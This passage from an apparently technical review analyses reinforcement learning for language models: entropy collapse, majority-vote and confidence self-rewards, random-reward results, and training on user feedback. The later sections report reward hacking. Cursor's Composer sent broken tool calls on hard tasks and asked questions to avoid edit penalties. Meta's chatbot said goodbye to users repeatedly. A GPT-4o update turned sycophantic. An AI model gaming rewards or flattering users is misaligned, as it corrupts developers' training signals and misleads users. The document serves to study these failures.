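Later experiments support the finding that entropy falls during training, but not the idea that it must fall for accuracy to improve. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped, recovered and then stayed near that level, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus. Entropy also did not predict performance consistently. Its rank correlation with average accuracy was −0.89 on a programming benchmark,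 +0.42 on the 2024 AIME and close to zero on the 2025 AIME.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that another group improved performance by minimising entropy directly, and questions whether entropy affects performance. The safest reading is that the fitted curve describes one common way of training, in which entropy and performance change together.

Clipping also changes entropy. If the upper limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, training stops raising a rare token at 1% when it reaches 1.2%, but a token at 85% can never reach its limit, which would be 102%. Clipping at the top therefore holds back rare tokens and lowers entropy, while clipping at the bottom protects tokens that are becoming rarer. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this bias and uses the limits to prevent entropy collapse. Jin and colleagues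 saw the same pattern. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 prevented the collapse and increased entropy, and loosening the lower limit made the collapse worse.

They also trained on smaller and less varied sets of problems. Training on about 600 problems gave roughly the same accuracy as training on 17,000, but entropy generally fell further.

### When narrowing does harm

Narrowing is harmful when a model can no longer use a method that it needs for another problem. Losing a redundant way of writing the same proof does little harm, and losing wrong answers is the purpose of training. Researchers look for harmful narrowing by comparing two scores. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts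 is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 30% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@64 is almost 100%. If training raises the first problem to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@64 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem. Pass@1 matters more to someone who asks a chatbot once, while pass@64 matters more for a system that can check many attempts or for a later round of training, since both depend on rare successes.

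Narrowing among correct answers to one problem cannot lower pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) on that problem. In the table of two correct answers, pass@k rises at every row. It falls only if the narrowing spreads through shared weights, so that a method that came to dominate on some problems also displaces the alternatives on problems where it fails. The 20-token experiment showed the narrowing, but it used only one prompt and so could not have shown this drop in pass@k.

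Tests on full models show signs of this narrowing. When Jin and colleagues made more updates per batch, the training reward rose, but average accuracy on mathematics tests improved by less than one percentage point and pass@64 fell. The trained models also became overconfident. They gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong responses, and the gap between the two shrank.

Guessing inflates pass@k. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 64 random guesses almost always include the right answer.

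### Strategy collapse

Huang and colleagues measured the coupling between solutions to mathematics problems and argue that narrowing can end in a sudden loss of accuracy. They group responses into strategies by how updates affect them, without considering what the text means. Two responses are neighbours if their coupling is positive and if their couplings with each other sampled response differ by at most a fraction ε of the largest coupling. Responses with exactly the same neighbours form one strategy. With ε = 0.05, these groups roughly matched the solution methods that another language model identified.

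Their main theorem concludes that, with high probability, nearly all the probability for a given problem soon moves to a single strategy and stays there for about 1/η updates. Its conditions are:

- training by plain gradient descent, comparing each policy with the one just before it;
- large training and test sets drawn from the same source, with accuracy neither zero nor perfect;
- responses much longer than one token but much shorter than 1/η, with 1/η in turn much smaller than the cube of the length.

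A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and responses of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens satisfy the conditions on scale. The proof also assumes the couplings stay fixed while the strategies compete, but couplings between real responses change as the model learns.

A second theorem gives a minimum number of strategies that a model needs to reach a given accuracy. Huang and colleagues use both theorems to explain that collapse occurs because training keeps removing strategies until fewer than this minimum remain.

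That step is the weakest part of the argument. The first proof estimates the effect of one update as proportional to the learning rate η times the square of the response length, and the second as proportional to η alone. For a 1,000-token response at the usual learning rate, the first estimate is about 1 and the second about one in a million, ignoring constants. A policy cannot both concentrate almost completely and stay almost unchanged over the same stretch of training, so the contradiction may come from the estimates and not from any need for variety.

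The minimum is also too low to support the argument, because it counts the strategies for different questions separately. For 500 questions at 80% accuracy, the paper's approximate formula gives a minimum of about 290 strategies in total. A model with only one strategy per question already has 500, and if each is reliable, it can answer every question correctly.

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Accuracy improved and then fell abruptly in two model families and under five training methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty. But in the sample output from a collapsed model, the model still appears to have a method. Asked for the eighth term of a geometric sequence, it finds the ratio, applies the right formula and reaches 273,375/703,125, but then simplifies this to 9/25 instead of 243/625. One example proves little, but this error is as consistent with numerical or optimisation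 problems as with a lost strategy.

### A warning index

Comparing the full gradients of many responses takes too much memory during training, so Huang and colleagues use the gradient with respect to the logits, v, for each of the G responses to a prompt:

index = ‖Σv‖² / Σ‖v‖².

The index is 1 if the vectors are unrelated and G if they are identical. The researchers used measurements from before training to set an alarm at 1.013, three standard deviations above normal. The index crossed this value early in training, well before accuracy fell, and later rose sharply.

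An early warning of collapse gives a developer time to act, but it is useful only if healthy runs don't trigger it. Huang and colleagues concede that on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, concentration need not lead to collapse, because different questions share the same four possible answers. The index measures how similar the updates have become, so a developer still needs held-out accuracy to know whether that similarity is harmful.

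### Why a fixed KL penalty may not be enough

The policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty with weight β multiplies the reference model's odds between two strategies by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their average reward. Huang and colleagues use this to show that a large enough Δ/β puts almost all the probability on one strategy. If the reference model splits its probability evenly among four strategies, the best one gets at least 99% once its average reward exceeds the second-best's by 5.7β, which is only 0.0057 when β = 0.001. They prove similar results for a KL penalty with its arguments reversed and for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL.

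Weak penalties have this limit, but a larger β would preserve more variety for the same lead in reward. In theory, even a weak penalty keeps the original odds between strategies that succeed equally often. In practice, those odds can shift if measured rewards differ slightly by chance or if the run stops far from the optimum.

### What each remedy changes in the update

An entropy bonus in the objective is the most obvious remedy, but it spreads probability over all outputs, including wrong ones. In the 20-token experiment, a stronger bonus kept probability more evenly spread among the correct tokens but also raised the probability of incorrect tokens. The problem is worst on easy prompts, because when every response to a prompt is correct, GRPO's advantages are all zero and only the bonus drives the update.

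Other methods keep the same objective but change how much individual tokens count. Entropy falls when an update makes a likely token more likely or an unlikely token less likely. It rises when an update makes a likely token less likely or an unlikely token more likely. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) sorts updates into these four kinds. Cui and colleagues restrict updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, either by clipping them (Clip-Cov) or by penalising their movement (KL-Cov). The *Recipe* documentation for verl, the training software, gives average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Jin and colleagues reduce the weight on tokens with positive advantages, which they identify as the main cause of the fall in entropy.

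*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds an entropy term to each token's advantage, capped so that it cannot turn a penalty into a reward. This reinforces uncertain choices more in successful responses and penalises them less in failed ones. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) similarly reinforces uncertain choices more strongly in successful responses, and it penalises confident choices more strongly in failed ones.

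All these methods act on tokens, and a model can vary its wording while always using the same approach. The practitioners' report *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends Clip-Cov but found that it slowed collapse and did not always prevent it. In one run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated. In another run, with Clip-Cov, an early improvement was followed by a collapse in response length.

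Lochab and colleagues act directly on the balance among correct responses. Their objective for each prompt is

log Z − τ KL(u‖q),

where Z is the total probability of a correct response, q is the policy's distribution over correct responses, u is the uniform distribution over them, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In training, the method (UCPO) shares out the positive advantage that GRPO would give to the correct responses, with larger shares for the less likely ones. The total stays the same.

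The practical update favours an even split less strongly than the objective does. In the example with two correct answers, setting τ to 0.2, as in the language-model experiments, shifts the expected logit changes from 0.15η and 0.10η to 0.145η and 0.105η. The gap between the two logits still widens, but a fifth more slowly. If every response to a prompt is correct, there is no advantage to redistribute, although the objective would still favour a more even split.

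Lochab and colleagues compared the method with GRPO and five alternatives on five mathematics benchmarks. Each cell gives average pass@1, then average pass@64:

| Method | What it changes | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Nothing (comparison) | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 |
| Entropy bonus | Objective, over all outputs | 41.6 / 75.0 | 48.0 / 81.7 | 31.4 / 69.0 |
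| KL-Cov | High-covariance tokens | 41.1 / 74.0 | 48.8 / 81.7 | 31.6 / 70.3 |
| Entropy in the advantage | Credit for uncertain tokens | 40.1 / 75.5 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 32.1 / 72.4 |
| Pass@k reward | Reward for the whole group | 35.1 / 77.9 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 28.8 / 71.1 |
| Focal scaling | Weight on easy prompts | 39.1 / 77.4 | 46.7 / 81.2 | 31.8 / 71.6 |
| UCPO | Balance among correct responses | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

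UCPO had the highest pass@64 on all three models, but it lowered pass@1 by two points on the smallest and very slightly on the others. Rewarding pass@k directly lowered pass@1 far more. The researchers also measured the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that did not appear in the model's other correct solutions to the same problem. UCPO raised this share from 0.182 to 0.215, while the entropy bonus lowered it to 0.154, which supports the argument that a general bonus adds the wrong kind of variety. Some of the differences in pass@64 amount to only a few problems. The largest gain over GRPO on a single benchmark with the same model was 13.3 points, or four problems, since a year of the AIME has only 30.

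Reweighting can only help with methods the model still samples. To address this, Huang and colleagues propose Mesh Learning, which changes the sampling itself. Before training, a stronger language model writes four short hints for each problem, each naming a different method without working out the answer. The model being trained generates a separate group of responses for each hint. A regularising term then compares how much the log-probability of each method's correct responses has risen since training began, and pushes up those that have gained less. At test time the model gets no hint and proposes a method itself.

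Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 43.3% for the best of the other methods. Its pass@128 was 32.6 points higher, far more than would be expected from a gain in reliability alone. The advantage was smaller on MATH-500, where it scored 86.8% compared with 84.3%.

Giving the same hints to the other methods brought little or no improvement, so the hints alone don't explain the result. But Huang and colleagues report no run that used the balancing term without the hints. It is therefore unclear whether the term could preserve enough variety by itself or needs a stronger model to keep suggesting approaches that the trained model would otherwise have stopped trying.

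## Rewards computed from the model's own answers

Repeatedly training a model on its own samples can narrow the range of its answers, even when a program checks every answer. If the reward also comes from the model, a mistake it makes often can receive as much reward as a correct answer. Developers still try such rewards because many problems have no known answer to check against and the training often works well at first.

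### Votes, confidence scores and self-judging

A majority-vote reward depends only on final answers. The training program samples several responses to a prompt, finds the most common final answer, and gives a reward of 1 to the responses that end with it and 0 to the rest. A vote can be more accurate than a single attempt. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote among 32 responses is almost always right, even though most attempts are wrong. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, the vote usually rewards that answer.

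A confidence reward scores a response by the probabilities the model assigned while writing it, so the only information it adds is how sure the model already is. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several versions. One uses the average log-probability of the tokens, and another uses the probability of the whole response. A third, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary.

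Rewarding the log-probability of a whole response, without dividing by its length, is the same as minimising the entropy H. The expected reward is E[log π] = −H, and its gradient is E[log π ∇log π] + E[∇log π]. The second term appears because the reward depends on the weights, but it is zero, so the first term, which is the ordinary policy gradient, is exactly the gradient of −H.

In self-judging, the model is prompted to judge whether its own response is correct, and its verdict becomes the reward. This can add information when checking is easier than solving. In a Countdown puzzle, finding an expression that reaches the target may take many attempts, while checking one takes a little arithmetic. But the judge and the solver share weights, so an update that changes the answers can also change the verdicts.

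### Why the commonest answer takes over

The argument for collapse starts with a single prompt and enough responses in each vote that the most common answer always wins. If each update makes the winning answer more likely, that answer stays the most common and wins every later vote. Its probability therefore keeps rising towards 1, whether it is right or wrong.

Suppose the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.40, the right answer with probability 0.35, and many rare answers with a combined probability of 0.25. The wrong answer receives a reward of 1 and all others receive 0, so the mean reward is 0.40. The expected logit changes, ηπ(r − r̄), are +0.24η for the wrong answer and −0.14η for the right one. With η = 1, one update moves their probabilities to about 48% and 29%, so the wrong answer's lead grows from 5 percentage points to 19. If only the right answer had been rewarded,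 its logit would have risen by 0.23η.

In a theorem of this kind, He, Zuo and colleagues conclude that an answer's probability converges to 1 if that answer wins every vote and its probability rises at every update. These assumptions are not enough, because the increases could shrink so fast that the probability converges to a value below 1. This cannot happen if each answer has its own logit, because the leading answer's logit rises by ηp(1 − p) on average, where p is its probability, and this reaches zero only at p = 1.

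The theorem also measures its KL penalty from the current policy, which changes every round. A penalty for distance from the original model would stop the rise earlier. With β = 0.5, the wrong answer in the example would settle at 83% and the right one at 10%, but with β = 0.001, the wrong answer would still reach practically 100%.

In practice, votes use few enough responses that chance can affect which answer wins. With 16 responses, the correct answer in the example would win about 41% of the time, so it could gain an early lead and then become dominant through the same mechanism.

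He, Zuo and colleagues used a confidence reward to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems. When the model always chose the most likely token, training changed its answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer.

### Early gains and later collapse

On larger sets of problems, the same kind of reward can improve accuracy considerably before it fails. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards based on votes among 32 responses per problem. With two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy on held-out competition problems was roughly double its starting accuracy and about the same as when it was trained with true answers.

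The third training set, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did when training used true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. The reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped when accuracy collapsed. The model wrote almost random tokens, followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Training on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

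This does not follow from the single-prompt argument. If the model had settled on its most common initial answer to each prompt, its accuracy would have ended near that of the initial votes, which is usually higher than the accuracy of single attempts. Instead, the winning answers changed until the same answer won on almost every prompt. A model that gives the same answer to every problem earns full reward without solving any of them, and it can learn to do this because it uses the same weights for all prompts.

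In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. The model's accuracy improved temporarily but collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, its working reached the right results for a problem on preparing a sugar solution (68.4 grams) and one on the maximum speed of a wheel (τ₀/k), but it gave 0 as its final answer to both. All the sampled responses agreed on 0, so they earned the full reward of 1. Because the rewards were equal, there was also no gradient that could lead the model back to the right answer.

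Of the models Rahman and colleagues tested, only those specialised in mathematics improved under majority voting without collapsing. Using self-certainty as the reward led to collapse in every setting. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model benefited from majority voting after fine-tuning on worked reasoning, and benefited more if it had first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

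He, Zuo and colleagues tuned five rewards of this kind separately and found that nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even their most stable combination of settings collapsed at around 1,000 steps. The form of the failure depended on the reward:

- Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability.
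- Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

The number of training problems also affected stability. In 600-step runs with majority voting, the model remained stable when it trained on 32 or 128 problems, but not on 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with few problems, the model soon answers each one consistently and the updates stop, whereas with a steady supply of new problems, training keeps rewarding any rule that makes the model's answers agree on every problem.

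He, Zuo and colleagues ran a harder test on 32 problems, chosen because the initial vote on them was almost always wrong. The model became consistent on the wrong answers, as expected from the single-prompt argument, but its accuracy improved on two sets of competition problems outside the training set.

### Errors that cancel across prompts

Wilson, Huang and Huang (*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, October 2026) explain such gains by looking at the whole batch instead of one prompt. Because all prompts share the same weights, a prompt's own gradient has little influence on how the model's response to it changes. They measured that influence at less than 1% of the total change in batches of 64 or more prompts. A wrong label on one prompt therefore does little harm, but wrong labels do more damage if they push the weights in a common direction.

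The argument depends on how vectors add up. If B vectors of length 1 have an average cosine of ρ with each other, the squared length of their sum is

B(1 + (B − 1)ρ).

The length grows as √B when ρ = 0, but eventually grows in proportion to B when ρ is positive. Suppose the correct gradients for different prompts have ρ = 0.02, and a quarter of the prompts have wrong labels, each adding an error of length 1. If the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), their sum is 20% as long as the correct update in a batch of 256 prompts and 2% as long in a batch of 25,600. If the errors have ρ = 0.05, their sum is 41% as long in the smaller batch and 40% as long in the larger one, so no batch is large enough to remove them.

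In Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.022 between the correct gradients for prompts with a right majority. The cosine between voting errors was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. They then scored one set of responses from the 1.7-billion-parameter model in several ways. An agreement of 1 in the table means that the average update points in the same direction as with true rewards, after a correction for sampling noise:

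| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Agreement with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True reward, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True reward, 20% flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True reward, 30% flipped by response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty | not applicable | 0.90 |
| Response length | not applicable | −0.42 |

The error rate alone is a poor guide to how reward errors affect training, because it also matters which responses get the wrong reward. If a true reward r flips at random with probability ε, its average becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the group average removes the constant ε, so the update shrinks but keeps its direction. If the flips instead fall on the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, the errors favour short answers on every prompt, so they add up across prompts.

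Training runs on the 4-billion-parameter model gave some direct evidence that correct information spreads between prompts. Wilson and colleagues tested the model on 134 hard problems, almost none of which were in the training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps with a majority-vote reward, it was right on 13 of those 66 (19.7%). The rate expected from resampling alone was 7.3%, based on comparing two halves of the samples from the same model. Only 3 of the other 68 problems went from right to wrong. The numbers are small, but the gain is hard to explain if voting can only strengthen the answer that each prompt started with.

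Wilson and colleagues propose that majority votes can replace true answers when the errors differ from prompt to prompt, even if there are many errors. By this criterion, votes should fail when many prompts share an error, such as a common misconception, or when training returns to the same prompts until their errors accumulate. The stable runs on 32 problems seem to conflict with the second prediction, because the model saw each problem hundreds of times. Those runs may have stayed stable because the updates faded once the responses agreed, which the criterion does not take into account.

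Evidence from deliberately wrong labels is mixed. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answers, which resemble the errors that majority voting would produce. In most settings, accuracy held up with 30% of the labels wrong, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong. Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that none of five improved training methods repaired the damage from noisy data. This result would be surprising if the errors were unrelated from prompt to prompt and the batches were large.

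In Wilson and colleagues' own runs, training with votes raised majority accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2% by step 20, while training with true answers raised it to 84.5%. Their main comparison of gradients omits prompts where every response is right or every response is wrong, because true rewards give no update there. Votes still give an update on those prompts, and including them raised the misdirected part of the update from 43% to 75% of the length of the correct update, although the average direction stayed nearly the same. Hard training sets contain more prompts that the model never solves, which could help explain why collapse came sooner on DAPO.

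The runs lasted only 26 steps, while the collapses described above took hundreds. The errors also accumulated slightly faster over successive steps than unrelated errors would. The averaging argument therefore explains the early gains well, but it doesn't show that errors remain unrelated as training continues. The criterion no longer holds in the later collapses, because answering 0 to every problem is an error that all prompts share. It is still unclear how a model's scattered errors turn into a shared one.

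### Random rewards as a test

Some models have improved with rewards that carry no useful information, so an early improvement does not prove that votes or confidence scores carry any. If a coin flip gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, the average reward is ½ for every response, so the expected gradient is zero, as it is for a constant reward. The model still drifts at random, but there is no reason to expect the drift to improve its answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* proves that GRPO's advantages also average zero under this reward, even after division by their standard deviation.

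Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that Llama and OLMo models gained little or became worse, and that the improvement largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes this result to clipping. Without clipping, the expected gradient would be zero. Clipping restricts rare tokens more than common ones, so it can strengthen habits the model already has. One such habit in this model was reasoning in the style of computer code, which was associated with higher accuracy. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of responses using code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards.

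Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If a model has memorised many answers, any training that makes it more confident could raise its score.

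Later work disputes both explanations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful learning signal. It also reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so contamination of the Qwen mathematics models cannot fully explain the gains. The paper further argues that the fall in entropy caused by clipping is not the explanation. By contrast, *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* describes entropy reduction as the consistent driver under random rewards across many model families.

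Some researchers doubt the reported gains. Oertell and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. They attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and the evaluation. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained this way should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

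*Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Whatever the cause, a Qwen model's gain on an old mathematics benchmark is weak evidence that training on votes or confidence scores taught it anything. Wilson and colleagues tested a Qwen model on MATH-500, so this doubt applies to their accuracy gains. It applies less to their comparison of gradients, because the gradients from their random-reward control had no consistent direction.

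### Frozen labels and slow-moving anchors

The simplest way to break the loop is to stop the model from changing its own labels. Shafayat and colleagues stored the starting model's majority answers and rewarded agreement with them. A model that answers 0 to everything then gets no reward on problems with a different stored answer. Training remained stable, and accuracy was comparable to the best reached with votes recomputed during training. However, frozen labels do not correct the starting model's mistakes, so in the example with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, the wrong answer would still win the vote.

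Frozen labels may also slow learning. Wilson and colleagues relabelled the responses from step 20 of one run with the starting model's majority answers. These frozen labels were right on 33% of prompts and fresh votes on 35%, but the update from the frozen labels had 63% of the correct component, compared with 98% for fresh votes. Adam can make up for much of a steady reduction in gradient size, which may be why Shafayat and colleagues saw little loss in accuracy.

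A slow-moving anchor is a compromise between fresh and frozen labels. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *M-GRPO*, keep a second copy of the model whose weights are a running average of the current model's:

anchor ← m × anchor + (1 − m) × current.

With m = 0.99, each update moves the anchor 1% of the way towards the current model. A quarter of the responses in each vote come from the anchor and the rest from the current model. Only the current model's responses contribute to the update. Before the vote, the method discards responses with unusually low entropy to keep overconfident responses from deciding it.

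Bai, Wu and colleagues compared it with ordinary majority voting on Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Benchmark | Starting model | Ordinary voting, best | Ordinary voting, end | M-GRPO with entropy filter, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 61.5% | 79.2% | 47.5% | 79.75% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.8% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 8.75% | 14.2% |

M-GRPO's main benefit is that it ends training near its best accuracy, so the developer doesn't need true answers to pick a checkpoint from before the collapse. Without an anchor, increasing the number of responses per vote raised the best accuracy and delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

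An anchor offers less protection than a fixed label. The current model supplies 24 of the 32 responses in a vote, so when those agree they outvote the anchor's eight. The anchor's weights also move towards the current model's. With m = 0.99, the original weights make up half of the average after 69 updates and less than 0.01% after 1,000. M-GRPO was stable for the length of these runs, but a slow drift towards a shared answer could still shift the anchor too.

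Choosing easier problems also delays collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the third of DAPO where the starting model's votes were most decisive, which can be selected without true answers. Accuracy kept improving over three passes and reached about the same level as training on all of DAPO with true answers. They also found that a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO was enough to tell when to stop, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set.

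Self-judging can avoid the problem of agreement if the model is able to check its answers. In Countdown experiments by He, Zuo and colleagues, models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters judged their own solutions to 4,000 puzzles. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, as the models found wrong answers that they judged correct. The accuracy of the verdicts then recovered, the true success rate kept rising, and both models finally performed much better than versions trained on a confidence reward. The smaller model learned with only one of two judging prompts. Its instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

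## Rewards taken from users

User reactions, such as a thumbs-up, come from outside the model, unlike a majority vote among its own answers, so they seem a safer reward. Companies also get them free and in large numbers. But these rewards still depend on the model's outputs, because users react to what the model wrote, and what they read can affect what they ask later.

Let V be what a response is really worth to the user, r the average reaction to it (as a number), and o the probability that this reaction reaches the log. The developer wants to raise the average of V over all the model's responses. Training raises the average of r over the logged ones:

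Σ π o r / Σ π o.

These averages can differ for three reasons. The first is mismeasurement, where r differs from V, for example because a user likes a flattering answer that is wrong. The second is selective recording, where o depends on the response, so the model can raise the logged average by changing what gets logged. The third is that the model can change the users, so that the same response later gets a different reaction or the next log contains different prompts. A more accurate reward would fix only the mismeasurement.

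### A new Composer every five hours

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor extended this kind of training from its Tab model to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Each cycle trains on billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours, so the data stays on-policy or nearly so.

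Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different versions of Composer 1.5 to different groups of users. Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than a thumbs-up, because the user has had time to find out whether the code works.

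Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor built its log. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to send invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

### How discarding failures rewards them

This exploit follows from the update rule. Suppose that the model attempts a task with probability π, for an average reward of r, and otherwise sends a broken call, which the training program discards. Only the attempts produce updates, so the expected change to the logit for attempting the task is

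η π (1 − π)(r − b),

where b is the baseline. The logit for the broken call changes by the opposite amount. The expected update would be exactly the same if the program kept the broken call and gave it a reward of b. Discarding a response is therefore equivalent to scoring it as average, and training favours the broken call on every task where an honest attempt earns less than the baseline.

The problem can spread if the baseline is the average logged reward. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of task, which the model completes 90%, 70% and 20% of the time, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. The average rewards are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6, and the baseline is 0.2, so at first only the hardest tasks fall below it. Once the model sends broken calls on all of those, the baseline rises to 0.6, and the middle group falls below it too:

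| Tasks the model still attempts | Average logged reward | Success rate over all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.2 | 60% |
| All but the hardest | 0.6 | 53% |
| Only the easiest | 0.8 | 30% |

The logged reward quadruples while the real success rate halves. A separate baseline for each prompt would prevent this, because the average attempt would then have an advantage of zero no matter how hard the task was. But a real user's request usually arrives once and gets one response, so there are no others to compare that response with.

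These numbers are invented. Cursor caught the real exploit and fixed it by keeping broken tool calls in the log as negative examples. If a broken call gets the same −1 reward as a failed attempt, any attempt that might succeed has a higher expected reward than a broken call.

Composer also learned to avoid penalties while its outputs were still being logged. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and a clarifying question left no code to penalise, so it began asking questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop while monitoring the rate and changed the reward.

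Jackson and colleagues argue that real users nevertheless make cheating harder to get away with, because a person who wanted working code will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. They also point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so a simulated user adds errors. This is a strong case for training on real sessions, but it depends on the user's objection reaching the reward. Cursor was discarding the examples with broken tool calls, even though those users may well have objected.

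### Hearts and farewells

Meta trained its chatbot on a much rarer reaction. Users of Meta AI can add a heart to a message, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million responses to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the best-scoring of every four responses it generated, with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Live A/B tests compared three versions:

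| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (comparison) | (comparison) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave heart reactions. But Han and colleagues found that the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal.

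They describe the farewells as reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had typed gibberish or just "ok". But the farewells can explain only a small part of the gain. If an extra 2.1% of messages became twice as likely to get a heart, the overall rate would rise by about 2%, far less than the 28% gain. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, which may account for much of the rest.

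Selective recording may also have played a part. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the comparison, which could have shortened conversations. Suppose one conversation in a hundred ends with a heart and the chatbot sends ten messages in each, so the heart rate is 0.1% per message. If conversations shrink to 7.8 messages, the rate rises by 28% even though no more users give hearts. The published rate is per message, so it cannot rule this out.

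### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

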